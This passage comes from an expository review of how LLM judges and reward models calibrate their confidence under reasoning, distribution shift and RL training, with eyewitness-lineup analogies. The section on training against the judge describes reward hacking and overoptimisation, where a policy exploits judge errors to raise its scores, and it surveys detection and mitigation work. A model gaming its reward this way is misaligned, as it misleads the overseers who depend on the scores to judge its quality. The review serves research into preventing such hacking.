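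A judge can also be swayed by reasoning it didn't write. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had Qwen3-8B answer 500 factual questions, and it got 23% right. Judges then marked the answers with or without seeing the reasoning behind them.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer alone | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning | Right answers rejected, answer alone | Right answers rejected, with reasoning |
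|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

Reasoning made Qwen3-8B much more likely to accept wrong answers. Another copy of the model wrote the arguments it read, which is as close as the experiment comes to a judge reading its own argument. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught many more wrong answers but also rejected far too many right ones. Its accuracy rose from 76% to 84%, mainly because most of the answers were wrong.

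On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge rose from 75% to 95% when it saw the reasoning behind the answers. But the judge accepted 99% of the answers, and accepting all of them would have given 94% accuracy, since 94% were right. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and reasoning, even the strong judges accepted more wrong answers after reading the reasoning.

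Tu and colleagues also inserted true but irrelevant facts into the reasoning, and nearly all the judges became more likely to reject the answer. False facts had a larger effect. The judges therefore responded both to errors in the reasoning and to how smoothly it read. A judge's own argument usually reads smoothly, which may help explain why the judge ends up so sure of its conclusion.

None of these three groups measured how reasoning changed the judges' confidence. Accuracy alone can't settle which verdict is more useful. Suppose an immediate judge gives confidence 0.9 on 50 pairs and gets 45 right, then gives 0.5 on another 50 and gets 25 right. After reasoning, it gets 80 of the 100 right but gives confidence 1 on every pair. A person who can recheck 50 pairs could use the immediate confidence to find 25 of the 30 errors, leaving 5. The reasoned verdicts contain only 20 errors, but because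 their confidence is always the same, the person would have to pick 50 pairs at random, leaving about 10 errors. The best choice might be to keep the reasoned verdicts and use the first confidence to decide which to recheck. This would work only if the pairs with low first confidence are also the ones the judge gets wrong after reasoning.

### Speed and confidence in witnesses

*Comparing the strength of the confidence-accuracy versus response time-accuracy relationship* (Carlson et al., 2025) reports four preregistered experiments on whether a witness's decision speed or confidence better predicts accuracy. In each of 36 to 40 rounds, 456 students saw a face, did another task for a minute or two, and then looked at a lineup or a single photo. They rated their confidence immediately after deciding.

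The table shows accuracy in the least and most accurate groups when Carlson and colleagues sorted suspect picks by confidence or by speed.

| Experiment | Sorted by confidence | Sorted by speed |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 61% to 95% | 78% to 93% |
| 1 | 64% to 96% | 78% to 91% |
| 2 | 66% to 93% | 74% to 86% |
| 3 | 69% to 93% | 76% to 79% |

Correct picks were faster on average, but confidence distinguished correct picks from incorrect ones better than speed did in every experiment. The two measures together were more informative than either alone. In the three main experiments, fast, confident picks were more accurate than slow, confident ones. Among less confident picks, speed made a clear difference in only one of the three. For rejections, confidence was again less informative, and speed was almost uninformative.

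These results don't show that thinking longer makes a witness less accurate, because Carlson and colleagues measured how long people took but didn't make anyone hurry or wait. They suggest that evidence for a face builds up until it reaches a threshold, and that a strong memory gets there sooner. On that account, a slow pick is a sign of weak evidence, and the extra time need not have caused the error. The experiments also used many short rounds with students, which is quite unlike witnessing one crime.

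Response time has no useful equivalent when a judge gives an immediate verdict, because the model does roughly the same computation for an easy pair as for a hard pair of the same length. When the judge reasons first, the length of its reasoning can vary with difficulty. Qi and colleagues tested this length as a measure of confidence for GPT-4.1-mini and found an AUROC of 0.56 on news summaries and 0.57 on the Wikipedia claims. Like the witnesses' response times, it predicted accuracy only weakly.

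## When the prompts or responses change and the judge does not

A judge's weights can stay the same while users ask new kinds of questions, a different model writes the responses, or the problems get harder. The judge's confidence may then stop matching its accuracy, even if nobody chose the new material to get high scores from it. In the noisy-judge model, accuracy at a given margin falls as the judge's error grows, and the Bradley-Terry formula does not correct for this. For real judges, the size of the mismatch depends on what has changed.

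### Translated and scrambled summaries

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They had a small reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant compare pairs of summaries like those in its training data. Its confidence was the Bradley-Terry probability of the summary it preferred. They then machine-translated the prompts (which contain the text to summarise), the responses (the summaries) or both into French, German or Spanish. The table shows results averaged across the three languages.

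| Translated | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% | 14.53% |
| Prompts | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Responses | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% |

The model was already badly calibrated on familiar English text, but new responses hurt its performance more than new prompts did. Translating the responses lowered accuracy by 6.6 points and raised the ECE by 5.5 points, while translating the prompts lowered accuracy by 2 points and reduced the ECE.

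If the model was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 87% on the original pairs, 81% with translated prompts and 86% with translated responses. Translating the prompts therefore made the model less confident, although its accuracy hardly changed. With translated responses, it made more mistakes but was almost as confident as before.

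One likely reason is that a strange prompt affects both scores in ways that cancel out in the margin, while strange responses can disturb each score separately. Another possible reason is that the model makes little use of the prompt. LeVine and colleagues also scrambled the text by inserting, deleting or replacing words at random, and even completely random prompts reduced accuracy less than they expected. A model that can still choose between two summaries when the original text is gibberish must be judging them largely without reference to that text. It will handle new prompts well, but it may miss errors in how a summary reports its source.

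Lightly scrambling the responses lowered accuracy faster than confidence, so the model became more overconfident. With heavy scrambling, confidence fell too, and calibration ended up better than on clean text. This improvement isn't very reassuring, because a judge that can't tell two pieces of gibberish apart will be right half the time and can be perfectly calibrated by giving 0.5. LeVine and colleagues point out that the original labels may not apply to heavily scrambled text, and that scrambling doesn't represent any real change in data. The translated pairs behaved like lightly scrambled ones, with about 15% of words altered. Light scrambling is the more worrying case in practice, since most unfamiliar text still looks fairly normal.

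They also tried to detect unfamiliar pairs from the overall level of the two scores, using

−ln(e^(score of A) + e^(score of B)).

This separated translated responses from the originals with an AUROC of 0.73, and translated prompts with an AUROC of 0.63. It also detected scrambled text better than the model's confidence did, so the scores contained information about unfamiliarity that the margin omits. It may not work on other reward models, though, because training doesn't fix the overall level of the scores.

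### Newer judges on other benchmarks

A model can stay fairly well calibrated on a new dataset. *RewardUQ* reports RewardBench results for models trained on about 62,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI preferences. The ECE stayed below 0.1 for models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. The smaller models rarely gave high confidence, and were slightly overconfident when they did. The researchers had chosen training settings that kept the ECE on UltraFeedback within 0.05, so an ECE near 0.1 would mean the error had at least doubled.

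RewardBench's pairs also tend to be easy to judge, and larger real differences in quality can make up for larger errors by the judge. Radharapu and colleagues' judge also looked well calibrated on RewardBench, but not on JudgeBench.

In *CAMEL*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured a judge's confidence as the difference between the log probabilities of the two verdict tokens, before the judge wrote any reasoning. On a dataset of 80,000 preference pairs, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose steeply with this difference, and they report a strong correlation across models and benchmarks. After fine-tuning, the same model's one-token verdicts were right 90.5% of the time on RewardBench, 74.8% on RM-Bench and 65.2% on JudgeBench.

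They don't report calibration on these benchmarks, but their default cut-off suggests that the probabilities are poorly calibrated. They treat a verdict as doubtful if the difference is below 5, yet a difference of 5 corresponds to a probability of 0.993, which would leave little doubt if the probabilities were well calibrated.

### Losing the scale or losing the order

On new data, a judge's confidence can stop matching its accuracy (a loss of calibration) or stop ranking correct answers above incorrect ones (a loss of discrimination). *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gives an example in which discrimination fails without changing the overall figures. A judge gives half the answers a 0.25 probability of being correct and the other half 0.75, and on familiar questions both numbers are accurate. They remain accurate in one new subject, but in another, the answers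 given 0.75 are right 25% of the time and those given 0.25 are right 75% of the time. The scores have the same distribution in both subjects, and half the answers are right in each, but the calibration error is 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

Suppose instead that answers given a confidence of 0.75 were right 50% of the time and those given 0.25 were right 10% of the time. Both scores would be too high, but the answers with higher confidence would still be right more often, and a few labelled answers would be enough to recalibrate the scores.

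Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee good calibration on new data without labels or further assumptions. If every new answer gets the same score, the share that is right could be 25% or 75%. Any probability we assign to that score will be off by at least 0.25 in one of the two cases.

In the experiments, LLM judges stated the probability that an answer was correct and could not add an explanation. The questions came from eight sources and covered mathematics, code, summaries and yes-or-no questions. For the eight smaller judges, the Brier score averaged 0.414, much worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always saying 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.125 to 0.875 across judges and subjects, so the scale was unstable.

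The evidence about the order is weaker. AUROC averaged only 0.61 and differed by 0.117 on average between subjects. But each subject had only 24 test answers, so chance alone could produce differences of about that size. The order was poor, but it may have been fairly stable across subjects.

They also tested whether a correction learned in one subject works in another. They fitted two constants on one subject, much as Peng and colleagues did for WildReward, and applied them to another. The Brier score got worse in 34% of these transfers, and in 55% for four stronger judges, apparently because those judges' raw scores were already better and a correction from another subject was more likely to harm them.

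Changing only the responses also made a difference. With the original responses, the borrowed correction worked slightly worse when the two subjects differed more in accuracy, but the correlation was 0.25 and could have been chance. When a second model answered the same questions, the correlation fell to 0.09. We can therefore infer little about how confidence has changed from how much accuracy has changed.

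### Harder problems and different solvers

The clearest example of a lost scale comes from process reward models, which score unfinished solutions. People often read the score as the probability that the solution will reach the right answer. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Know What You Don't Know* by having language models finish each partial solution many times and counting the successes. They compared MATH500, a set of moderately difficult mathematics problems, with problems from the AIME, a much harder competition.

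The table shows results for one process reward model. The last two columns give the solver's accuracy on the AIME, first with a single attempt and then when the process reward model picked the best of 64 attempts.

| Solver | ECE, MATH500 | ECE, AIME | One attempt | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.4% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0.28 | 2.7% | 5.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.16 | 0.40 | 9.3% | 15.0% |
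| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.10 | 0.35 | 8.9% | 11.7% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.13 | 0.48 | 7.8% | 18.3% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.11 | 0.51 | 14.1% | 26.7% |

For the last four solvers, the ECE more than doubled on the AIME. Yet the process reward model's picks beat a single attempt for five of the six solvers, so it could still distinguish better attempts from worse ones to some extent. With only 60 AIME problems, the smaller gains amount to one or two problems and could be luck, but the gains for the two R1 models are more convincing.

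Picking the best of 64 attempts at one problem is more like a pairwise verdict than the ECE test is, because equal optimism about every attempt doesn't change their ranking, though it can change how they rank against attempts at other problems.

If higher confidence still goes with higher accuracy after the prompts or responses change, it may be possible to recalibrate the confidence values. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) reports that a correction learned from MATH problems also improved calibration on the AIME for process reward models that already ranked solutions reliably.

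Process reward models also have a problem that judges of finished responses avoid. Their scores are predictions, and the outcome depends on which model continues the solution, which the process reward model isn't told. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) separates the two sources of error. If s is the score, q₁ the success rate of the solver it was meant to describe and q₂ the success rate of the solver now at work, then

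s − q₂ = (s − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂).

Suppose the judge gives a score of 0.8 when the original solver would succeed 70% of the time and the new one 30%. Of the total error of 0.5, 0.1 is the judge's own mistake and 0.4 comes from the change of solver. In the paper's tests of both sources of error, overestimation was worse on unfamiliar problems. Whether a finished answer is right doesn't depend on which solver might have continued it, so Park and colleagues' figures probably overstate how much worse a pairwise judge would do on hard problems.

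### A judge built to give probabilities

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested a judge designed to avoid some of these failures. They work at FuturixAI, which builds the judge, but the model is public, so others can check the results. The judge has about 26 billion parameters, and FuturixAI trained it on general decisions rather than preference data. It takes a description of a situation, a question and up to 255 named options, such as "correct" and "incorrect". An added component called a decision head turns the model's last hidden state into a probability for each option. The model does this in one pass without writing anything, so the result is a first confidence. Agnihotri and Kapoor asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the answers to remove position bias.

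They compared the decision judge with two others. One was the Qwen model FuturixAI built it from, with preferences read from its token probabilities using the same prompt and averaging. The other was an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs. They used the same 100 labelled examples to correct each judge's scale. The table gives accuracy, then the Brier score.

| Test | Decision head | Token probabilities | Reward model |
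|---|---|---|---|
| PPE (single answers) | 73.5%, 0.184 | 65.8%, 0.222 | 66.8%, 0.217 |
| JudgeBench | 78.0%, 0.297 | 70.8%, 0.373 | 74.4%, 0.352 |
| RM-Bench | 89.1%, 0.160 | 84.8%, 0.219 | 95.1%, 0.079 |
| RewardBench 2 | 85.2%, 0.214 | 84.7%, 0.215 | 89.4%, 0.153 |

(Outside PPE, the Brier scores seem to add up the error over all the options, which makes them larger, so they are only comparable within a row.)

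The decision head beat the token probabilities on three tests and tied on the fourth. The reward model did far better than both methods on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, whose preference comparisons resemble its training data, but worse than the decision head on the other two tests. How well calibrated a judge appears may therefore depend largely on how familiar the task is.

Agnihotri and Kapoor put the reward model's scores for single answers through the logistic function. Before any correction, the results averaged 0.90, but only 47% of the answers were right, and the ECE was 0.455. Correcting the scale with 100 labels cut the ECE to 0.073. A single Bradley-Terry score is not a probability, so the initial gap is not evidence of overconfidence. It also doesn't show whether the same model's margins are overconfident on pairs.

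One of Agnihotri and Kapoor's own checks suggests that the decision head and the token probabilities differ in more than the readout, although they say that is the only difference. On PPE, a new head trained on the original Qwen model's hidden states improved the Brier score from 0.217 to 0.198, and one trained on the decision model's hidden states improved it to 0.177. About half the advantage came from having a trained head, and the rest from changes that the decision training made inside the model.

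### High confidence in five subjects

The PPE answers came from five sources, 1,024 from each. The next table covers the answers that the decision judge, before any correction, gave a probability above 0.9 of being correct. The last column is the likelihood ratio (how much high confidence multiplies the odds that an answer is right), calculated from the published percentages.

| Subject | All answers right | Answers above 0.9 | Of these, right | Likelihood ratio |
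|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 36% | 128 | 87% | 12 |
| Mixed academic questions | 48% | 224 | 94% | 17 |
| Following instructions | 50% | 197 | 91% | 10 |
| Graduate science | 39% | 49 | 76% | 5 |
| Code | 60% | 487 | 74% | 2 |

In the first three subjects, the judge's high-confidence answers were about as accurate as they should have been. High confidence was much less reliable in graduate science and code, but the two cases differ. The judge gave high confidence to only 5% of the science answers, so its confidence seems to have reflected the subject's difficulty, much as witnesses make fewer confident identifications after seeing someone from a distance. There were only 49 of these high-confidence answers, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 85%.

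On code, the judge's high scores overstated how often answers were right and were much less useful for picking out right answers than in mathematics. The judge gave high confidence to 48% of the code answers, and that confidence only about doubled the odds that an answer was right. In mathematics, it multiplied the odds by 12. High-confidence answers were right 74% of the time on code and 87% of the time in mathematics, and these figures are fairly close only because the code answers were more often right to start with. Correcting the scale would turn "above 0.9" into 0.74, which is accurate but not much more informative than the 60% we would assume without the judge.

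Agnihotri and Kapoor also applied the two constants fitted on mathematics to the other four subjects. The decision judge's ECE fell in all four, for example from 0.096 to 0.074 on the mixed academic questions and from 0.162 to 0.142 on code. The same procedure raised the ECE of the token probabilities in all four, including from 0.199 to 0.300 on following instructions.

The constants help explain the difference. The correction lowers a probability of 0.9 to 0.85 for the decision judge and to 0.69 for the token probabilities. Only 36% of the mathematics answers were right, and a large correction that suits such a low success rate can do harm where half the answers are right. Together with Afrin and Shihab's failed transfers, this suggests that a transferred correction is safest when the judge needed little correction originally.

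### What the judge cannot see

Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the overconfidence to missing information, which keeps the judge from finding problems that should lower its confidence. A judge that reads a program without running it can't detect the unusual input that makes the program fail a hidden test, and graduate science may require knowledge that a model of this size lacks.

That explains the judge's mistakes but not its high confidence. Suppose 100 programs look equally good and 74 of them pass the hidden tests. A judge that only reads them can't tell which 26 will fail, but it could still be perfectly calibrated by giving every program a confidence of 0.74. It would only need to know how often good-looking programs fail. Labelled examples can supply that rate, and refitting the two constants on 100 code answers cut the ECE to 0.090.

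Another result suggests that some of the information was visible after all. The reward model can't run programs either, and it is less than a third the size of the decision judge, but it was better at separating right answers from wrong ones in both code and graduate science. At least part of the decision judge's trouble must therefore come from how it reads the answers.

The reward model's confidence fell as heavy scrambling made the text obviously strange, much as a witness can allow for having seen a culprit from far away. A program with a hidden bug gives the judge no obvious reason to be careful, just as witnesses usually have no way of knowing that the police have found an innocent man with almost the same face as the culprit.

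## When a policy is trained against the judge

A police search can turn up an innocent man who looks almost exactly like the culprit, which rarely happens by chance. Wixted and Wells describe the case of Michael McAlister, who spent 29 years in prison for a sexual assault that another man had committed. McAlister became a suspect because he resembled a composite sketch that the victim had helped to make. The victim then identified him, and no other evidence at the trial linked him to the attack. The real attacker, a serial rapist, looked strikingly like him.

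A good sketch records the witness's memory. A suspect the police find with it will match that memory whether or not he is guilty, so the match is weak evidence against him. Searching with a surveillance image creates the same problem. In signal detection terms, innocent suspects become more familiar while the witness's threshold for high confidence stays the same. Semmler and colleagues put that threshold at 2.36 for people who had seen someone at a short distance. An innocent stranger's face would pass it 0.9% of the time. If a sketch raises the average familiarity of innocent suspects by 1, their faces will pass it 8.7% of the time.

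Wixted and Wells's remedy is to choose fillers who share the suspect's resemblance to the culprit. If a sketch led the police to the suspect, the fillers should look like the sketch too, not just fit the witness's verbal description. An innocent suspect will then no longer stand out, even though he still looks like the culprit.

Training a policy against a judge is a similar kind of search. Ordinary changes in prompts or responses are unrelated to the judge's errors, but reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more common, whether they score highly because they are good or because the judge overrates them.

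Fresh comparisons between the current policy's responses serve the same purpose as matched fillers in a police lineup. The good and bad responses in these pairs both have the features that now earn high scores, so the labels show what still separates good from bad. These comparisons take more work, because someone has to label them, whereas the police already know that the fillers are innocent.

### What ideal training would do

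Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the usual objective. Training looks for the policy with the highest average value of

score − β × (distance from the original policy),

where the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets the size of the penalty. For a response with score r, the best possible policy has

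new probability = old probability × e^(r/β) / Z,

where Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, calls this exponential tilting and argues that it can amplify the errors of a reward that doesn't match true quality.

With ideal training, tilting changes how often each score occurs on any one prompt but not how accurate that score is, because it multiplies the probabilities of all responses with the same score by the same number. Suppose 100 of the old policy's responses to a prompt had a score of 2, and 80 of them were good. If training makes responses with that score five times as common, 400 out of 500 will be good, which is still 80%.

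The same holds for pairs if we know both scores. It may not hold if we know only the margin, because a margin of 1 can come from two low scores or two high ones. Suppose verdicts are right 80% of the time when the scores are 0 and 1, but 60% when they are 4 and 5. If 90% of the pairs with a margin of 1 have the lower scores and the rest have the higher ones, accuracy is 78%. Training with β = 2 makes the higher-scoring pairs about 55 times as common relative to the others. They then make up 86% of the pairs with this margin, and accuracy falls to 63%.

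A margin can also be as accurate after training as before. In the noisy-judge model, suppose each response's score is its quality plus an unrelated error, both normally distributed with a variance of 0.5, as in the earlier starting point where a margin of 2 was right 92% of the time. Ideal training with β = 1/3 raises the average score by 3, half from better quality and half from error in the response's favour. A margin of 2 is still right 92% of the time, because both responses in a pair gain the same error on average, which cancels when their scores are subtracted. Inflated scores therefore don't prove that the judge's confidence on pairs has become unreliable.

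### Why real training is harder on confidence

Even if training followed the formula, most of the judge's scores would fall in a range that earlier tests had barely covered. In the last example, half of the new policy's responses score more than 3 points above the old average. The old policy produced such a response about once in 740, so a test on 1,000 of its responses would include only one or two. High scores may have been unreliable from the start without anyone noticing.

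Training also changes which prompts the high scores come from. Suppose a judge gives every response either a high or a low score, and training multiplies the odds of a high score by 10. The share of responses with high scores then rises from 80% to 98% on easy prompts and from 10% to 53% on hard ones. High-scoring responses are right 95% of the time on easy prompts and 60% on hard ones, both before and after training. With equal numbers of easy and hard prompts, the overall accuracy of high-scoring responses still drops from 91% to 83%, because a larger share of them now comes from hard prompts.

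The formula also treats each response separately, which real training can't do. A policy's parameters affect all its responses, so rewarding a confident tone on one prompt can make that tone more common on many others. The policy may then combine habits that almost never occurred together before training. Two responses with the same score no longer have to keep their old proportions, as they do under the formula.

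*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this in the internal representations of a reward model designed to discard irrelevant features. GPT-4 was used to identify reward hacking, in which a policy gets high scores by exploiting the judge's errors. The hacked responses lay far outside the cluster of the original policy's responses, while the trained policy's normal responses stayed inside it. The pattern appeared across four language models and 15 datasets.

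These outliers suggest a way to monitor training without labels. Miao and colleagues calculate how unlikely each new response would be under the original distribution, and track the share with a probability below 1%. Tracking this share can help detect when the judge is evaluating unfamiliar responses, but it would miss hacked responses that the reward model represents as ordinary.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* that a policy's responses to the same prompt grow alike late in training, and that reward models often give them nearly identical scores. In the noisy-judge model, closer responses make confident verdicts rarer and less accurate.

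An LLM judge with a coarse scale may stop distinguishing between responses. In *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B graded reasoning written by a policy during training. It gave the top score to 573 of 600 samples, so a top score provided almost no information about which reasoning was better. The average was 0.990 out of 1. These samples don't show whether the judge's scores were already this high before training.

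### Rising scores and falling quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton set the pattern for research on this problem in their 2022 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels are too expensive to collect throughout training, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. According to the summary of their findings in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), when a policy is trained against an imperfect reward model, that model's scores can keep rising while quality, as measured by the gold model, eventually falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

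In the noisy-judge model, ideal training never lowers average quality, so if average quality falls, the model is missing something. Perhaps responses with very high scores were always poor, but the old policy rarely produced them. Or training may have led the policy to produce new kinds of response that the judge overrates. The drop alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

The average does show that the judge is wrong about some pairs. The small reward model tends to prefer responses from the end of training to those from the point where quality peaked, while the gold model tends to prefer the earlier ones. A larger margin then means more confidence in the wrong response. But the average shows nothing about pairs in which both responses come from the end of training, because errors they share cancel out. Overoptimisation is therefore a greater risk for a developer choosing between checkpoints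 than for one choosing between two samples from the same checkpoint.

The reward model's training labels partly determine how soon quality falls. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) trained two versions of a 3-billion-parameter reward model, one on clean preferences and one on noisy ones. The gold score kept improving when a policy trained against the clean version, but declined late in training against the noisy one. In a separate comparison on helpfulness, the policy trained against the clean version had a win rate of 74.3%, compared with 48.7% for the other policy.

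Average scores can also hide which verdicts caused the harm. In many training methods, the policy writes several responses to a prompt, and each response's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) assume that reward hacking often begins when the judge's scores give an advantage the wrong sign, so that training encourages a response it should have discouraged.

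They measure confidence in the sign by asking how far the reward model's final layer would have to change to reverse it. The answer is

size of the advantage / distance of the response's features from the group's average.

Suppose one response has an advantage of 1 and a feature distance of 4, and another has an advantage of 0.5 and a feature distance of 1. Their confidence values are 0.25 and 0.5, so the sign of the advantage is more reliable for the second response, even though its advantage is smaller. An ordinary margin would rank the first response higher. The new measure lowers the confidence in a high score if the response is unusual for its group.

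When Ono and colleagues gave responses with fragile signs less weight in training, the resulting policies had the highest win rates under the gold model in most of their tests. The reward model also stayed more accurate on the policy's responses. Because the method considers changes only to the final layer, it can't detect errors in the features themselves. Ensembles of reward models have a similar limitation. Ono and colleagues cite research by Eisenstein and others in which policies still exploited features that every member of an ensemble wrongly rewarded.

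### Updating the judge as the policy changes

If a judge is unreliable on new responses, the obvious remedy is to label some of them. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes how developers collect comparisons from a policy, train a reward model on them, train the policy against that model, and then repeat the cycle with the new policy. This is the closest equivalent to choosing the fillers in a police lineup by the same resemblance that led police to the suspect.

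Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to get some of the benefit without new labels. They point out that a reward model can't represent human preferences perfectly, and that ordinary training puts its errors on responses the original policy rarely produces. Once the policy has changed, those responses may be its most common ones, and collecting more comparisons from the original policy won't help, however many.

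Their solution is to retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy would be more likely to produce. The weight of a pair is

(new probability of A / old probability of A) × (new probability of B / old probability of B).

If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to write A and three times as likely to write B, the pair counts six times when the reward model is retrained. The first test of this weighting was a toy problem with two-dimensional actions in place of text. The original reward model quickly lost accuracy as the policy changed, and true reward rose at first and then fell. Retraining with the weights let the policy keep improving until it was close to the best possible one.

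They then trained language models to summarise posts and answer chat prompts, with a gold reward model in place of human raters. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's response to a reference response. The last column shows the results when they retrained the judge twice during training.

| Policy and task | Before reinforcement learning | Judge never retrained | Judge retrained twice |
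|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 17.8% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 28.1% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 27.5% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 31.6% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 12.5% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 39.3% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains on summaries are large, and for Pythia 1B they held up on average over three random seeds. However, the weights may not account for most of them. Each time Ackermann and colleagues retrained the judge, they also began penalizing distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a separate test with a single seed, this change alone, without retraining the judge, raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. That is about two-thirds of the improvement from the full method, which reached 71.7%.

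The weights were also nearly equal. Full weights make the results very unstable, so in the language experiments Ackermann and colleagues raised each weight to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014. A newly trained judge may help simply because its errors differ from those the policy has already learned to exploit. Comparing it with a judge retrained with equal weights would test this.

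The instability is hard to avoid. The effective sample size, the usual measure of how much information weighted data contain, is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Suppose scores are normally distributed and training raises the average by one standard deviation. Then 100 old comparisons carry about as much information as 14 new ones. If the average rises by three standard deviations, as in the earlier example, matching one new comparison takes about 66 million old ones. The same arithmetic applies to using old labels to check the judge's calibration on the new policy. Reweighting can help when the change is small, but a large change calls for new labels.

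Huang and colleagues update the judge continuously, also without new labels. They feed the policy's hidden states into the reward model and train the reward model's smaller components on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each group. The reward model's accuracy on a standard set of preferences rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another, and the policies improved too.

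Better accuracy doesn't guarantee better calibrated confidence. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training uses human choices, so the loss penalises large margins when the judge is wrong. In Huang and colleagues' method, the judge's own scores decide which response counts as better, so the loss tends to reward larger margins even when the verdict is mistaken. They describe the updated rewards as well calibrated, but they base this on the pattern of average rewards rather than on a comparison of confidence with accuracy.

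### Calibration during a training run

Agnihotri and Kapoor made that comparison. They used the decision judge from the previous section to train Qwen3-1.7B on 5,584 competition mathematics problems. The reward for each answer was the judge's probability that the final answer was correct. They corrected these probabilities with two constants, which they had fitted on 1,024 answers from four other models and kept fixed during training.

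Each run lasted 100 steps, and at each step the policy wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems, or 25,600 answers in all. Agnihotri and Kapoor marked every answer against an answer key, which let them see whether the judge's confidence remained accurate as the policy changed. In most runs, the marks had no effect on training. They ran the same experiment with token probabilities from the underlying Qwen model, with the answer key and with random rewards. The table gives each final policy's accuracy on MATH500, along with the judge's calibration during training.

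| Source of reward | Accuracy on MATH500 | ECE during training | Average reward minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | | |
| Random | 72.8% | | |
| Token probabilities | 75.5% | 0.141 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
| Decision judge | 76.8% | 0.074 | −0.04 to −0.06 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | | |

The decision judge trained the policy about as well as the answer key did. The judge was slightly underconfident throughout, and the average reward it gave never rose above the policy's true accuracy. If the policy had been learning to exploit the judge, the reward should have risen faster than accuracy. The policy's answers grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens on average, but they grew just as much when the answer key supplied the reward, so the policy was probably not lengthening them to exploit the judge.

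The decision judge also ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.956, compared with 0.943 for the token probabilities. When only one of the eight answers to a problem was correct, the judge scored it highest 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the token probabilities and 12.5% for random scores. Each method judged the answers from its own training run, so the two weren't compared on identical answers.

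The decision judge's ECE was about half the other judge's, but the difference between the two trained policies (1.3 points on MATH500) could have been chance. Part of the reason is that an error that is the same for every answer in a group doesn't affect this kind of training. If the judge's probability is 0.05 too low on all eight answers, their advantages don't change. In 57% of the groups, the answers were all right or all wrong, so better ranking could not help much.

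*SWE-RM* (2025), a paper on reward models for software engineering, argues that miscalibration feeds directly into the policy's updates. This is a fair concern when the size of the error varies between answers. But good calibration isn't enough for useful training, because a policy can learn nothing from a judge that gives every answer the same probability, however well calibrated the judge is.

### Overconfidence on hard problems

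In another experiment, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the policy for 50 steps on only the 1,758 problems it had solved in at most three of eight attempts. The judge gave an average probability of 0.28 that an answer was correct, but only 17% of the answers were. Its ECE was 0.11. The policy still improved, reaching 74.1% on MATH500. A policy trained on the same problems with the answer key reached 75.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

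The judge could still tell right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.89. It gave a probability above 0.5 to 65% of the correct answers and to 9–10% of the wrong ones. Because only 17% of the answers were correct, the base-rate formula implies that an answer scored above 0.5 was right only about 58% of the time. At the same rates, that figure would have been about 87% if half the answers had been correct.

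Base rates may also explain why the judge was too cautious in one run and too confident in the other. Only 36% of the answers used to fit the two constants were correct. The policy probably did much better than that on the full training set, and it did much worse on the hard problems. A correction fitted at 36% would tend to give probabilities that were too low on the full set and too high on the hard problems. The full set also contained the hard problems, so the judge may have been overconfident on them there too, but its caution on easier problems would have hidden this in the average.

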